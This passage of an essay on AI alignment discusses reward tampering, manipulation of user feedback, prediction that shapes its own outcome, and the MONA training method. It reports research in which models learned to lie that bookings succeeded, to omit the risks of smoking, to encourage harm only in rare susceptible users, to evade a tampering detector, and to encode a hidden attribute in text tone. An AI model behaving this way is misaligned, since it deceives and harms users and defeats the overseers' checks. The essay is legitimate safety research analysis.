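The approval figures are for one of two learning algorithms. With the other, decoupling reduced tampering from 26% to 12%. The detector had caught every case of tampering by an earlier agent, but an agent trained against it learned to evade it by moving each block a little at a time. Most of the improvement came from the switch to approval. The agent optimised approval one step at a time, so it had no reason to set up later opportunities to tamper.

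The cancellation works only if tampering raises the scores of all actions equally. An adviser who turns a customer into a fan of one brand raises the customer's rating of that brand's televisions and no others. Asking this customer about a different recommendation wouldn't cancel that increase, so the judge has to be someone the adviser hasn't influenced. The shop could give a second person the customer's original requirements, the specifications of the televisions, and the price and repair record of the one the customer bought, so that they know how the purchase turned out. Showing them the chat would give the adviser a chance to persuade them too.

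### Finding the users who can be persuaded

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) trained a language model on approval and disapproval from simulated users, over several rounds of conversations and retraining. In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model mentioned the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another, users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, then made their choice and rated the rest of the conversation. Those who tried it enjoyed it, and the model learned to leave out the risks.

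If ratings were delayed until after the user got to the airport, the user would know that the booking was false. Delay might not help with the smoking advice, because users were already rating the advice after acting on it, and the damage from smoking can take decades to appear. Williams and colleagues say it is unrealistic for every user to have a good experience, but they suspect that a model could learn which users probably would.

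Their best evidence for this comes from simulated therapy conversations, where some users gave good ratings when the model encouraged drug use, violence or theft. The model could read a short description of each user. Even when only 2% of users would reward such encouragement, it learned to encourage them and to give everyone else appropriate advice.

A model that can tell users apart can learn to answer each kind differently if it sees enough examples, so it can learn to manipulate susceptible users even when they are rare. This behaviour is hard to detect in averages. If 2% of users are susceptible and manipulation raises their ratings by a full point, the overall average rises by only 0.02 points. Standard tests of flattery and toxicity also showed no difference between this model and the original.

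Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the harm by mixing in examples of safe behaviour, but this had little effect in the therapy conversations, even when the safe examples made up 75% of the training data. They also used another model to remove harmful conversations before training. This stopped the lies about bookings, but the trained model began to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

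All the users were language models, and the conversations lasted only one or two steps. Training over longer conversations was too unstable to produce significantly more harm. The experiments are therefore good evidence that training can find weaknesses the judges already have, but not that a model would slowly change what people want in order to get a better rating later.

### Replacing reward with a prediction

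One proposal is to train a model without reward, using ordinary supervised learning on text and on questions with known answers, and then ask it for the best action. The hope is that the model would predict which action people will call best in hindsight, since it learned the meaning of "best" from people's answers. A system that maximises reward has a reason to tamper with whatever measures the reward, while a pure predictor has no goals for the world. According to this argument, mistakes in the training data would make the system less competent but not less safe.

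This is plausible for random errors, which at worst push the model's advice in no consistent direction.

Bias differs from random error because a correct prediction of a rating includes the bias. Suppose that customers will rate honest advice 4.0 stars in hindsight and a persuasive sales pitch 4.5, although the pitch serves them worse. A system that maximises the rating will choose the pitch. A perfect predictor that is asked which option customers will rate higher will also choose the pitch, because the question itself asks for the option with the highest rating. A more accurate predictor will choose the overrated option more reliably, so greater accuracy makes the system less safe in this case.

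The proposal would still remove the danger that a system tampers with a meter, which can earn a high reward, because people who discover the tampering won't call it the best action. A model trained mostly on ordinary questions may also repeat conventional advice instead of searching for the action that people would overrate most. It would then copy a bias without enlarging it much, but would also be less likely to find excellent actions that nobody has thought of.

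Christiano, Cotra and Xu discuss a similar problem in training a model to answer honestly. Wherever people are consistently wrong, a model that imitates their answers fits the data better than an honest one. They consider an error rate well below 1 in 10,000 tolerable if the honest model takes 10,000 examples to learn. They suggest penalising an answer only when people are confident that another is better, and rechecking examples that have an unusually large influence on the model. These remedies are meant to make honesty fit the data better than imitation, but a developer who asks a model what people will say in hindsight is asking for imitation.

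### A card that depends on the answer

The proposal needs a model that predicts outcomes without choosing the prediction that makes itself true. In the suggested test, someone with an ordinary deck asks the model whether the next card they put down will be a heart. If the model answers yes, they will find the queen of hearts and put it down. If it answers no, they will put down a random card. Yes is certain to be right, while no has a 75% chance of being right. A model that chooses its answer to be right will therefore say yes, while a pure predictor is supposed to say no, because a random card usually isn't a heart.

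But a pure predictor also has to predict its own answer, since the card depends on it. If it expects to say yes with probability q, the chance of a heart is

q + (1 − q)/4,

which is above one half whenever q is above one third. A predictor that expects to say yes should say yes. So should one that considers both answers equally likely, because the chance of a heart is then 62.5%. An answer of yes therefore doesn't reveal which kind of model gave it.

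Changing the odds doesn't fix the test. If only one of the two answers would be right more than half the time when given, both kinds of model will give it. If both answers would be, the pure predictor will give whichever one it expects to give. The testers could control this expectation by first showing the model convincing evidence that it almost always answers no. A pure predictor would then say no, while a model that chooses its prediction in order to be right would still say yes.

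A model's recommendation can change the hindsight judgment it is meant to predict. Suppose that action X is good for the customer, while action Y is worse but leaves the customer convinced that it was best. The customer will later call X best if the model recommends X, and Y best if it recommends Y. Either recommendation correctly predicts the customer's judgment, so rewarding accuracy doesn't favor X over Y.

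The proposal responds by adding training examples that do favour X. In one, the model can win a text game fairly or by exploiting a bug, and fair play is labelled as best. Several earlier versions of the model would vote on new examples, and training would use only the examples that nearly all of them accepted. This could catch a mistake that only the latest version makes, but not one that every version learned from the same data. The system's safety would depend on how well these examples generalise, because a lack of reward does nothing to make the system choose X.

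### Forecasts that change what they forecast

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) surveys research on predictions that change reality, which can make them fail or come true. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, trace the problem to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that any influential economic forecast would change what people did and so invalidate itself. In 1954 other economists found a partial answer: if the outcome varies continuously with the published forecast, at least one forecast will still be right after publication.

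Suppose the shop tells customers what share of buyers will later call a certain television the best choice. If it predicts p, the true share turns out to be

R(p) = 0.2 + 0.6p,

because people tend to like what they expect others to like. A prediction of 50% comes true exactly. The shop would also reach it by ordinary retraining. If it first predicts 20%, 32% of buyers call the set the best choice. A prediction of 32% leads to about 39%, then 44%, and so on towards 50%.

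Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call a model stable if it does at least as well as any other model would on the data produced while it is in use. They compare stable models to echo chambers, because the new data doesn't contradict them. Retraining leads to a stable model if people's behaviour doesn't respond too strongly to the predictions and some technical conditions hold.

A stable prediction can still be a bad one. The expected squared error of predicting p for every buyer is

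R(p)(1 − R(p)) + (R(p) − p)².

The average squared error is 0.25 for a prediction of 50%, and 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.20 for a prediction of either 0% or 100%. The only prediction that comes true therefore has the largest squared error. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves more generally that a forecaster can always learn predictions that match the outcomes on average, even if people's responses jump suddenly. It also proves that these predictions may explain none of the differences between outcomes and may have the largest possible error.

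A system that chose its predictions to minimize their eventual squared error would announce 0% or 100%, because doing so would make customers' opinions more uniform and easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning. The card question also separates accuracy gained by steering from accuracy gained by learning.

The shop can't detect the effect by checking whether its predictions come true. It could instead hide the prediction from a random 5% of customers and train only on their ratings. Uesato and colleagues mention a similar earlier proposal, the counterfactual oracle, which learns only from cases where nobody saw its answer. The method suits forecasts better than recommendations, because nobody can tell how a recommendation turned out unless someone acts on it. To learn about recommendations, the shop would need customers who bought the same television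 without hearing from the adviser.

### What judging in advance costs

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested a training method of the same name that avoids using real outcomes. An overseer approves each step based on how useful it looks for the future, and training optimises only the current step. In one experiment, a language model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then used the rewritten text to decide whether to accept each application. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to hint at nationality through the tone of the rewritten text, describing the same finances more favourably for some applicants than for others. With MONA it didn't, and its decisions were about as good as they could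 be without knowing nationality.

The hints came back when the researchers had a fixed copy of the model make the decision from each rewritten text and based the reward on the result. Farquhar and colleagues see this as a warning about hindsight feedback, including the simulated hindsight that Liang and colleagues used in the shop. An adviser could similarly learn to nudge the simulated customer in ways that improve the result but that the judge wouldn't approve.

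Judging in advance has drawbacks. MONA doesn't stop a trick that works in a single step, such as a false claim about resolution that the customer believes. Farquhar and colleagues would leave such tricks to other methods. MONA also discourages good actions whose value the overseer can't see. Their example is a move the Go program AlphaGo made in 2016, which leading players first took for a mistake. They don't recommend MONA for current systems because they think developers can still usually detect and correct misbehaviour in them.

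The known problem with shopping advisers is that customers believe false claims, and hindsight reduces it considerably. In the study by Liang and colleagues, far fewer buyers regretted their purchase after hindsight training than after end-of-chat training. Nobody has shown similar harm from advisers that change what their customers want, although a study of ten scripted shopping scenarios would be unlikely to reveal it. The danger should be greater when an adviser talks to the same person for years about their health, work or politics, because less of its advice can be checked against specifications and it has more opinions to influence. A developer could look for this effect by having people who have never used the adviser rate the same outcomes. If long-term users grow steadily more satisfied with similar results than these outsiders are, the adviser may be changing how its users judge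 outcomes.
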